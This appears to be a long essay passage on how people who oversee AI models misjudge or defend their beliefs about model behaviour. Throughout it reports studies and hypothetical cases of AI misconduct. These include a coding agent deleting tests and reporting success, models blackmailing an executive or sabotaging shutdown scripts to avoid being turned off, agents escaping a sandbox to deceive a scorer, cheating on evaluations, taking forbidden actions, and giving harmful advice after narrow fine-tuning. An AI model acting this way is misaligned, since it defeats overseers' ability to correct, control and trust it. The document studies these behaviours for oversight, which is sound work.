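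*Broad Effects of Shallow Understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments in which people who tried to explain one thing also lowered their ratings of their knowledge of unrelated things. After trying to explain a zipper, for example, they reported knowing less about how snow forms. The attempt may make people feel more ignorant in general, which is a reason to doubt that they discover particular gaps in what they know about zippers.

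This limits what the exercise could do for oversight. If a manager asks an auditor to explain step by step why a model refuses dangerous requests, the auditor may well become less confident. But the auditor won't necessarily know which belief to doubt, and explaining how a zipper works might have lowered their confidence just as much.

### Seven ways to respond to a transcript

Chinn and Brewer (1993) drew on the history of science and studies of students to identify seven ways people respond to data that contradict their theory. In six of them, the person keeps the theory, sometimes with small changes. According to Klein and Baxter, this work showed that scientists deflect inconvenient data much as science students do.

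The list is easy to apply to AI, at least in theory. Suppose a coding agent cannot get a program to pass its tests, so it deletes the tests and reports that everything now passes. An overseer who believes the agent is honest reads the transcript. The remarks below are hypothetical.

| Response | What the overseer might say |
|---|---|
| Ignore the data | Nothing. The transcript goes into a folder. |
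| Reject the data | "The logging must be broken." |
| Decide that the data don't apply | "That was a contrived scenario," or "That was an old model." |
| Put off considering the data | "Let's see whether the next version does it." |
| Reinterpret the data | "It was only role-playing." |
| Change the theory at the edges | "It's honest, except when a task is impossible." |
| Change the theory | "It will sometimes lie about its own work." |

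Changing the less central parts of a theory can be hard to spot as a way of protecting it, because it looks a lot like learning, and sometimes it is. One student in the second garden path case went wrong this way. The student had attributed a murmur to a narrowed valve, which should have reduced the flow of blood to the lungs, but other findings indicated that the flow was high. To keep this diagnosis, the student proposed that the heart's two great arteries were also attached the wrong way round. That is a real condition, but a child with the full combination the student proposed would almost certainly not have lived to the age of five without treatment.

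Any of the overseer's remarks could be true. Testers do invent artificial situations, developers do fix faults in later versions, and language models do role-play in response to some prompts. Bad excuses are also hard to catch when each one covers a single transcript. An overseer can dismiss the first transcript because the model is old, the second because the scenario is contrived and the third because the model was role-playing, without considering why there are three. LITFL advises clinicians to track how much contrary evidence has accumulated, which would at least make the overseer look at the transcripts together.

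### Good reasons to keep a theory

Explaining away contrary evidence is sometimes reasonable. LITFL points out that if people discarded their mental models at the first anomaly, their understanding would probably get worse. Measurements can be wrong and witnesses can be mistaken, so one odd case is usually not enough reason to abandon a theory that has explained a hundred others.

Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, make a similar point about people who run complex systems such as operating rooms and power plants. These people get information in pieces, so they have to form a view early, and it is usually reasonable given what they know at the time. Woods and Cook use the term fixation only when someone persists with an assessment despite later opportunities to revise it. They also describe an opposite failure, "thematic vagabonding," in which a person jumps from one theme to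 the next and deals properly with none of them. Something like it happened in the second garden path case. A student, a trainee and a fellow considered only one of the diseases similar to the true one, the hole in the heart, until they reached the x-ray. The x-ray contained a classic sign of another disease, and they then considered only that one, which was also wrong.

Hindsight makes people's reasons for dismissing evidence look worse than they were. Woods and Cook cite a 1991 study by Caplan, Posner and Cheney, who asked anesthesiologists to judge the care in a set of cases. The anesthesiologists rated the same care as substandard when they learned that the patient had come to harm, and as acceptable when the outcome was neutral. Someone who already knows that an AI model turned out to be dangerous will find it easy to call an earlier dismissal of evidence a knowledge shield, so the label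 is only useful if people can apply it before they know the outcome.

One way to test an excuse for contrary evidence is to ask whether it implies something that someone then checks. One of the two senior cardiologists noted that a valve can be too tight to click, which would have explained the missing click and kept the valve diagnosis possible. But a valve that tight would have changed other findings in the file, and those changes were absent, so the expert turned to an obstruction below the valve. The student's excuse, that whoever examined the patient had misjudged the sounds, could also have been checked in a clinic by listening again. The student had only a typed file and couldn't do this, but was wrong to treat the question as closed.

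Some good excuses take a lot of work to check, and the test has no rule for how many excuses can fail before an overseer should give up the theory. But an overseer can use the test on the day a transcript arrives.

### The dispute over scheming

AI researchers call it "scheming" when an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. During 2025 they argued over how much evidence of scheming existed. Much of the evidence consisted of striking transcripts from artificial tests, so people seriously made the excuses listed in the table.

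The best-known criticism came from Summerfield and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, they compare research on scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. When the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, some people thought she had invented a word for it, but she may just have been naming two things in view. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that people studying scheming risk doing the same. They recommend continuing research on scheming with more rigor.

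People can shield alarming beliefs from contrary evidence as well as comforting ones. Someone convinced that a model schemes can treat each sinister transcript as proof and explain away each harmless one by saying that the model is hiding its intentions. That explanation might be true, since models sometimes detect that they are being tested, but it needs checking as much as the claim that a model behind a sinister transcript was only role-playing.

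In a few cases, researchers have checked whether an explanation that dismisses contrary evidence is correct. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave models control of email at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 percent of runs. The scenario was contrived, and the researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown. If the model was playing along with an obvious test, as a skeptic could say, it should have blackmailed more often when it took the situation for a test. In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the model to consider first whether the situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where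 it stated that it was in a test.

That result is evidence against the simplest form of the role-playing excuse. It isn't conclusive, because what a model writes about its situation may not determine its behavior. It also doesn't address the objection that an agent in ordinary use will rarely have a motive for blackmail, the material for it and no better option.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models a set of math problems and told them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. If so, clearer instructions should end the sabotage.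 When they rewrote the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the sabotage stopped in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and in the OpenAI models they tried.

The skeptics had run the experiment, and its results favored their explanation. Palisade then tested more models and more wordings. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter et al., 2025) reports that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when explicitly told not to. The sabotage rate reached 97 percent in some conditions. Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain only part of the behavior. The rest still isn't proof of scheming, because a model might disable a shutdown script just to finish its math problems.

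All of these models date from 2025, so an overseer responsible for a newer one can fairly object that the results are old. That objection also implies that the newer model will leave the shutdown script alone, which the overseer can test.

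## Common oversimplified accounts of language models

The beliefs that people defend about language models often begin as slogans. Lin collects several, including "glorified autocomplete," "stochastic parrots" and "the average of the internet," and the more flattering "superhuman reasoners" and "proto-agents." Some began as careful arguments. "Stochastic parrots" came from a paper about model size, data sources and the harms of humanlike text, and the claim that models join words without reference to meaning was only one part of it. Lin argues that such a phrase becomes a problem when people detach it from the original argument and use it as a complete account of language models. Researchers and policymakers do this as well as the general public.

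Lin's article is a conceptual analysis with no data of its own, but it cites studies of people using AI. Users in these studies confused generating text with searching for it, misunderstood what a chatbot's memory stores, and changed their judgments of accuracy and risk when the chatbot seemed more human. The studies are about ordinary users, but auditors and red-teamers may make different mistakes.

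### Lin's six misconceptions

Lin describes six misconceptions. Each contains some truth but ignores a distinction that matters.

| The belief | What it gets right | What it runs together | The mistake that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's just autocomplete." | Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token. | How developers trained the model and what the finished system does | Underrating a model that can use tools |
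| "It's the average of the internet." | A model learns which continuations are likely. | The probabilities a model has learned and the particular answers people see | Assuming that bland answers are inevitable |
| "It just copies its training data." | Models sometimes reproduce passages word for word. | Information in the weights, in the context and in outside storage | Treating every answer as a copy, and so overlooking where copying is a real risk |
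| "It remembers everything I say," or "It remembers nothing." | The weights stay fixed during use, but a product may keep separate records. | The same three places where information can be | Trusting a chatbot to have learned from a conversation, or assuming that it keeps no data |
| "Safety training is a removable filter." | Some products do have separate filters. | Changes to the weights and programs outside the model | Expecting to remove safety training without side effects |
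| "It thinks like a person," or "It understands nothing." | Models do many tasks well without a humanlike mind. | Competence and agency | Reading desires into fluent prose, or dismissing real ability |

Several of these mistakes come from judging a whole system by its model and forgetting its tools. Results also depend on the people using the system. In a 2024 trial that Lin describes, GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, but doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than that group. In a later trial, the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately, and the doctor then received an AI-written synthesis of the two assessments. Doctors reached 82 to 85 percent accuracy, against 75 percent with conventional resources. Lin credits the new workflow, though this isn't certain because the trials were separate.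 GPT-4's score alone was clearly a poor guide to what doctors would achieve with it.

Describing a language model as "the average of the internet" is too simple, but partly true. AlphaEvolve, which combines language models with an automatic check on their proposals, improved on the best known solutions to several of 67 mathematical problems, which an average of existing work could not have done. But Lin also cites research in which people who wrote stories with AI help produced work that readers found more creative, and that was more alike from one writer to the next. This sameness seems to be a common but avoidable result of using the default settings.

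### The best case for each side

A good deflationary argument can accept that language models are capable. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, 2024) quotes Shanahan's version, in which many tasks that demand intelligence in people can be reduced to next-token prediction with a good enough predictor. If so, an impressive answer is no reason to suppose that a model has beliefs or intentions. This is a useful caution for overseers, who shouldn't take a fluent apology as evidence that a model will act differently next time.

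Grzankowski replies that next-token prediction describes how engineers build and train a model, but doesn't explain why the model gives one answer and not another. Similarly, it is correct to say that a chess program outputs legal moves, but this doesn't help an opponent predict which move it will choose.

The cruder version is still common. Springer Nature Communities' *Beyond the Hype*, a list of ten myths about language models, counters the myth that models understand as humans do by stating that they are statistical systems that predict tokens. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) complains that deflationary arguments from a June 2025 article were still circulating.

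The humanlike account is also strongest in its modest form, which holds that describing a model as if it had goals is often the quickest way to predict what it will do, whether or not the model is conscious. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. An overseer who thought of the agents as determined contestants might have expected this behavior, which the autocomplete account gives little reason to expect.

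However, comparing models to people encourages further predictions that may be wrong. A person's character is fairly stable from one setting to the next, so someone who pictures a model as a person will expect honest conduct in one task to carry over to others. They may also accept the model's explanation of its own behavior without question. Researchers are still studying whether models can report accurately on their internal states. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine described experiments that test this by injecting "thoughts" directly into a model.

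### What Lin's distinctions leave out

Lin's four distinctions are themselves a simplification, and some of the claims that go with them are too definite. Lin writes that language models lack humanlike understanding, unified beliefs or intentions, and consciousness, but concludes, more defensibly, that the framework doesn't settle whether they understand or have agency.

The account of safety training is also slightly oversimplified. Independent groups retrained or edited DeepSeek-R1 so that it answered politically sensitive questions, and they report that it kept most of its performance on benchmarks. Lin, who describes this work, calls the censorship "partly editable." Someone who expected to remove it without much loss of performance would therefore have been partly right. The fact that two behaviors depend on the same weights doesn't show how closely they are linked.

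A company may also keep logs of conversations with its current model and use them to train the next one. The claim "It doesn't learn from my chats" could then be false of the product a year later, even if it is true of the current weights.

For overseers, the most important thing Lin's framework omits is probably what a model tends to do without being asked. Lin's practical question about understanding and agency is which tasks a system can reliably perform and what kind of agency people attribute to it. A manager who plans to leave a coding agent running overnight also needs to know how often it cheats when it gets stuck. Knowing that the agent is competent or deciding that it isn't a person doesn't answer this. Lin's framework is good enough for explaining where a chatbot stores information, but it may be reductive for the manager's decision.

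### Dimensions of difficulty in AI behavior

Readers can also look for missing details using the eight dimensions of difficulty that Feltovich and colleagues proposed for biology. The table applies all eight to AI. Its last two rows come from the same researchers' list of forms of reductive bias.

| Feature of the subject | What an overseer might assume | What can happen instead |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | A model is like a parrot, or like a person. | Its behavior depends on billions of numbers that fit neither picture. |
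| Continuous | A model either understands a subject or doesn't. | It has partial competence that varies with the question. |
| Dynamic | The new version behaves like the old one. | An update makes a particular behavior worse. |
| Simultaneous | A model writes one word at a time, so it works in simple steps. | Many calculations contribute to each word at once. |
| Organic | Each refusal comes from a particular rule. | Refusals come from training that changed the whole network. |
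| Interactive | Training on one task affects only that task. | It changes conduct on unrelated tasks. |
| Conditional | A good instruction works on every model. | It helps with most models and backfires with a few. |
| Nonlinear | A little bad data does a little harm. | A small share of bad data has broad effects. |
| Varied within a category | One company's models behave alike. | They differ severalfold on the same test. |
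| Several causes | All models break rules for the same reason. | The same violation follows different stated reasoning. |

This argument by analogy has several weaknesses. The AI studies measured models, not their overseers, so they can show that an assumption is false but not that overseers hold it. Some rows also fit badly. For example, language models do produce text one token at a time, and an overseer probably loses little by thinking of them that way. The categories are so general that they could fit almost any surprising result. The medical researchers also studied something fairly stable, since a heart works much as it did in 1988, while an AI product may change within a month.

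Recent evidence supports some rows. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulated tests more often than two earlier OpenAI models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that models became dishonest across different subjects when only 1 to 5 percent of their training data was contaminated.

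*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on a set of hacking exercises. A strict warning against cheating reduced it from 33.0 to 8.5 percent of attempts overall, but four models cheated more when warned. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* contrasts how two models in AISI's tests reasoned about breaking rules. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a forbidden action and then took it anyway. Claude Mythos Preview acknowledged the rule but treated its own case as an acceptable exception.

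### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on about 6,000 examples of code that contained security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the answers included telling users to electrocute themselves, recommending violence as a way to make quick money and calling for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

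Betley's team also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that neither produced the effect. The educational version is the more informative control because it contained nearly the same code and changed only the apparent reason for writing it.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20 percent of answers on eight questions the team had selected and 6 percent on 48 it had preregistered.

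Researchers still disagree about the cause. Giordani attributes the effect to fine-tuning that erodes a model's earlier safety training. Another explanation is that a model trained on bad examples adopts the persona of someone who would write them, and does so in every context. Nadaf tested the persona explanation on one model with 14 billion parameters. Nadaf gave the model identical answers after two introductions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Nadaf recorded the difference in the model's internal activity, then blocked that pattern while fine-tuning the model on harmful data. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding the pattern to a model without any harmful fine-tuning raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4 percent.

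This is fairly strong evidence that the pattern can cause misaligned answers. But blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data, which may be partly why the block prevented misalignment. Nadaf's model also did not reproduce the original contrast. It gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the educational version.

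Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how similar each test question was to the training data. Questions closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of -0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data. They averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time, so individual questions are probably harder to predict. Models that were only told to act evil showed no such pattern, which suggests that fine-tuning does something different from assigning a role. The same training content also produced about half as much misalignment when written as computer code as when written as advice.

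*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which questions will draw misaligned answers afterward. The misalignment is therefore broad but uneven, and an auditor who asked a fine-tuned model a few questions far from its training data could easily miss it.

Newer models still show emergent misalignment, though to very different degrees. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They excluded test questions on the subject of the fine-tuning. Their score is the rise in the rate of bad behavior divided by the largest rise possible. If a model's rate rises from 20 to 60 percent, the score is 0.4 divided by 0.8, or 0.5.

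Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. The two newest models had the lowest averages, which is encouraging, but Qwen3.8's score may be low because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched, and Gemma-4-31B scored 0.425 on deception despite averaging only 0.079. All of these models have downloadable weights. Faisal also cites research published in August 2026 by Anthropic, a leading closed developer, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior.

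A single rate can also hide changes in a model's behavior. The eight models fine-tuned on the insecure code averaged a rate of zero on Betley's original eight questions, even though the code had raised their discrimination score by 0.18. Domingues and colleagues also compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions. In 68 percent of the pairs, the two models' scores differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behavior.

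An overseer who knows only the headline result could therefore replace one oversimplification, that narrow training always has narrow effects, with another, that any bad training data makes a model behave badly in general.

### Different models from the same company

People often talk about "Google's AI" or "the leading models" as if each were one thing. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that lets readers check how alike such models are. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the scoring or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal describes one case in which an agent asked to free up space in a shared storage area deleted a large file that another team was still using.

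Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released within days of Neon, cheated in 18.6 percent. According to Faisal, the older Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8 percent. Rates also varied among Anthropic's models, with Claude Opus 5 at 14.1 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1 percent.

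The figures are rough, with an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5. Small differences between models may therefore not be real, but the gap between Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large for this uncertainty to explain. Part of that gap presumably comes from progress between generations, which an overseer might have expected. The developer's name is still informative, since the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is too imprecise a basis for deciding whether to approve a particular model.

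Cheating may not be a single kind of behavior either. In Kouremetis's hacking exercises, all but one of the 22 models cheated under the ordinary instructions, and cheating accounted for 37.1 percent of apparent successes. Those models came out before GPT-6.2 Astra, so the two sets of results don't conflict. But a low rate on Gray Swan's everyday tasks is weak evidence about how a model would behave in a hacking test. Counts of cheating can also be too low. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reads its transcripts may miss some cases.

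### Uneven skills

One oversimplified account is that models can be ranked from weaker to stronger and that a stronger one will do better at everything. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) examined 900 records of three models doing simple office work on a computer. The models had to create files in a folder that didn't exist yet, copy particular lines from a long document, calculate averages from spreadsheets and look things up in a database.

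Llama 4 Maverick has more than twelve times as many parameters as Granite 4 Small, but did only slightly better on some of the tasks. DeepSeek V3.1 was the most reliable of the three. It also beat an earlier DeepSeek model with the same architecture, which Roig attributes to additional reinforcement learning. In the wider set of results that the 900 records came from, models that led standard benchmarks often did poorly on this sort of work, and some newer models did worse than their predecessors.

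The mistakes would also surprise someone who thinks of the tasks as a person would. For an office worker, finding an average in one spreadsheet is much the same job whether or not the folder holds three irrelevant ones, but the models were prone to errors when irrelevant data was present. They also guessed how a database was organized instead of checking, and when an item they needed was missing, they sometimes substituted a similar one.

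Roig tested 2025 models with extended reasoning switched off. The best models of late 2026 probably handle simple file work much better, so the specific weaknesses Roig found are a poor guide to current systems. The more recent evidence is about conduct. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's tests of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The same models cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest. A single ranking from safest to least safe would therefore mislead an overseer on at least one of these tests, though this doesn't show that the models' skills are equally uneven.

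## How well people predict what AI systems will do

The tests of cheating and fine-tuning measured models, but other researchers have tested people by asking them to guess what an AI system will do and comparing the guesses with what it did. Most of the participants were members of the public recruited online, so these studies are direct evidence about how people judge AI but only indirect evidence about auditors and red-teamers.

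### Generalizing from one answer to another

People can't ask a language model every question, so they watch it answer a few and guess how it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalization function. They write it as b(x | x′, f), the probability a person gives to model f answering a new question x correctly after seeing its answer to question x′.

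Suppose someone gives a model a 50 percent chance of solving a problem in single-variable calculus. They then see it solve a problem in multivariable calculus, which students usually learn later, and raise their estimate to 90 percent. Here b(x | x′, f) is 0.9, and the person's belief has risen by 0.4. The inference would be sensible for a student, but a model may have one skill without the other.

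Vafa and colleagues give an example of how a better model can produce worse results. One model answers every arithmetic question correctly and fails at everything else. A second model answers every arithmetic and multivariable calculus question correctly but fails at single-variable calculus, so it is at least as good as the first on every question. People may see that the first model can only do arithmetic, but wrongly conclude that the second can do all of mathematics. If they have 100 questions of each kind, they give the first model only the arithmetic questions and get 100 right answers. They give the second model all 300 and get 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, which is a worse result if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

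An ordinary benchmark would miss this problem because it gives both models the same questions. The paper proves that when one model is at least as good as another on every question, there is nearly always some way of choosing questions that makes the weaker model look better. The proof doesn't show that people choose questions this way, so the researchers also ran a survey.

Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 benchmark tasks. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the survey increasingly used pairs that seemed likely to change it. The researchers trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, to predict when people would change their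 estimates. It predicted changes more often after a wrong answer (46 percent of the time) than after a right one (32 percent).

The team then scored eight language models, using BERT's estimates in place of people's actual beliefs. A model scores well if people would trust it on the questions it gets right and doubt it on those it gets wrong. The threshold in the table is how sure a person must be before using the model. At 99 percent, doubting a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as trusting a right one.

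| Threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (7B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.494 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.396 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.390 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.388 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50 percent threshold and the worst at 99 percent. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. The evidence for this is weaker than it may seem, because the differences at 99 percent are small and nobody in the study chose where to use a model. The score is also scaled so that GPT-4 gets almost no credit for making fewer mistakes. At the strictest threshold, the score mostly reflects how much people would trust a model on the questions it gets wrong, which is a little over 60 percent for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. A more robust finding is that people would be overconfident in all eight models on the questions they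 get wrong.

### Expecting an AI to be like a person

People seem to judge AI partly by what humans find difficult. In lab experiments reported in *Human Learning about AI* (2024), Dreyfuss and Raux found that people infer too much from an AI's failure at a task that is easy for humans. They may then reject a system that is good at most other things. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people also expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. That expectation can mislead them even within one subject. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that language models' performance varied widely between tasks based on the same dataset.

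People distinguish between AI and human performers. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical records of past predictions and attributed them to an AI, a human forecaster or a random device. A good record raised people's expectations most when they believed a human had produced it.

All of these experiments concern whether an AI will be right, but overseers also need to predict what it will choose when there is no right answer. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 people to make nine economic decisions and then to predict the average choice of an AI chatbot (GPT-4o) acting for a human user. Participants read the chatbot's exact instructions and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10 percent of its actual average choice.

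| Decision | People's average choice | Their average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Chance of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of the group's average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

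On all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also expected the AI to share their own tastes. For each extra token someone gave the stranger, they predicted the AI would give about a third of a token more. The same pattern appeared in a tenth problem that participants had not faced themselves, so they weren't simply repeating their earlier answers.

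GPT-4o had to answer without reasoning first, and a newer model might choose differently. He and colleagues accept that future models may come closer to what people expect. They think people's habit of projecting their own tastes onto AI will last longer, since participants with different tastes were all predicting the same AI and most had to be wrong.

Their mathematical model leads to a warning like Vafa's. A user who overestimates how closely an AI shares human preferences may delegate more decisions to it after an upgrade, including some it still makes badly, and end up worse off than before. This result is theoretical, because the experiment measured predictions, not delegation.

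### Judging whether an answer is right

Reviewers often have to decide whether to believe an answer that an AI system has already given. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which ordinary users don't see. They calculated this confidence from the probabilities that the models assigned to possible answers.

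When a right answer and a wrong answer were chosen at random, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75 to 78 percent of the time. The confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations was higher for the right one only 59 or 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so people would probably look less overconfident on an easier set.

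Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People did respond sensibly when an answer began with "I am not sure" or "I am sure." Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system whose wording always matched the model's internal confidence by keeping only the judgments where the two agreed. People then judged the model's answers more accurately, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most of them lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

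An overseer can't accurately predict how often a model will succeed just by asking it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chances of success on 1,140 Python tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could do from those they couldn't.

### What makes an algorithm predictable

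People can predict some complicated systems very well. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that this depends on three conditions. The idea behind the algorithm must be available, meaning that it comes easily to mind, and compact, meaning that a person can treat it as a single idea. It must also be aligned, meaning that the algorithm applies the idea much as the person would. This differs from the usual meaning of alignment in AI safety.

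The researchers tested the theory with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts on social media. Each person saw a feed ranked by one algorithm, practiced on pairs of posts with feedback, and then predicted which post in each new pair would rank higher. Five algorithms met all three conditions of being available, compact and aligned, including one that ranked posts by likes and one that used GPT-4o's ratings of writing quality. Ranking by the number of commas is simple, but it isn't available because few people think of it. A complicated formula that combines views, likes, toxicity and factual tone isn't compact. The researchers made some algorithms less aligned by adding random errors.

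People predicted correctly 85 percent of the time for the five algorithms that met every condition and 54 percent of the time for the others, where guessing would give 50. Meeting only one or two conditions did not clearly improve predictions. People found GPT-4o's ratings much easier to predict than a comma count, although GPT-4o is a vastly more complicated system.

The researchers also compared each participant's description of the algorithm with the real one. People whose description matched completely were right 97.5 percent of the time, and those with a close match 90 percent. Finding the right description was harder than predicting from it. Popowski and colleagues report that 61 percent of people reached a close or complete match when the algorithm met all three conditions, and under 1 percent otherwise. However, they list 125 people with such a match across the five predictable algorithms,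 whose groups averaged 50 each. That suggests a rate nearer 50 percent, which is still far above the rate for the other algorithms.

Part of this result was inevitable, because people who have an idea will predict an algorithm well if it applies the idea as they would, and nobody can predict random errors. The finding about availability is more informative for oversight. Among people whose algorithm ignored likes, replies and other signs of engagement, 44 percent thought it used them. Someone investigating a language model may similarly start with what is easiest to notice, such as its tone, though the experiment didn't test this.

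Many participants also protected a failing idea by making it vaguer. More than 50 said they added features after getting practice questions wrong, so that "newer posts rank higher" became some mixture of date, replies and likes. They usually didn't say how these features combined. Some combination will fit almost any ranking, so such an explanation is hard to disprove but of little use for predicting the next pair.

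### Chatbots that people configure themselves

People can misjudge how a chatbot will behave even when they wrote its instructions. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked 80 people to write a system prompt for a chatbot that would offer emotional support, then predict how strongly it would show each of 15 traits. Their predictions differed significantly from the researchers' scores on 11 of the traits. People expected the chatbot to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and factual, and less sycophantic, than it scored.

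Still, people who expected more of a trait generally got a higher score for it, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. They had a fair idea of which prompts would produce more empathy but overestimated how much.

The scores are a questionable standard because they are based on the model's internal activity rather than on what the chatbots said. To score a trait such as empathy, Karny and colleagues compared the model's internal activity when instructed to be empathetic with its activity when instructed to be cold. They then measured how far each participant's prompt moved the activity in the empathetic direction. This worked well for empathy but poorly for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. Participants also gave their predictions on a different scale, and the researchers acknowledge that the conversion may have exaggerated the errors. The study is therefore suggestive evidence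 that people overestimate how well their own chatbots will behave.

About half of the participants could see the scores as a colored chart before they talked with their chatbot. They rated the chart very helpful (5.98 out of 7), and most wanted to use it again. After the conversation, they trusted their chatbots more than the other participants did (5.60 versus 5.13). But they didn't revise their prompts more often, design chatbots with different traits, or feel better able to predict unintended behavior. The effect on trust is also uncertain, because the change in trust from before to after the conversation did not differ significantly between the groups.

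The experiment can't show whether the chart made predictions more accurate, since participants predicted the traits only before seeing it. For oversight, a tool that raises trust without improving prediction could be worse than no tool. One participant used the chart as a warning. They had asked for honesty, noticed that honesty had little weight in the chart, and then caught the chatbot giving false information.

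### Wrong models that work

People often get by with a mental model that is simple or even false. They can use a refrigerator without understanding thermodynamics. In the social media experiment, 8 percent of participants predicted at least 80 percent of the rankings correctly with a description that had little or nothing to do with the real algorithm. One participant put the shorter post first and was right 87 percent of the time, although the algorithm used a formula based on likes, retweets and views.

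These people benefited from correlations. In the pairs that tested ranking by likes, the post with more likes always had more replies too. Someone who thought the algorithm counted replies would have made no mistakes on these pairs, and had no practical reason to learn otherwise. This is a good argument against requiring every user of an AI system to understand it correctly.

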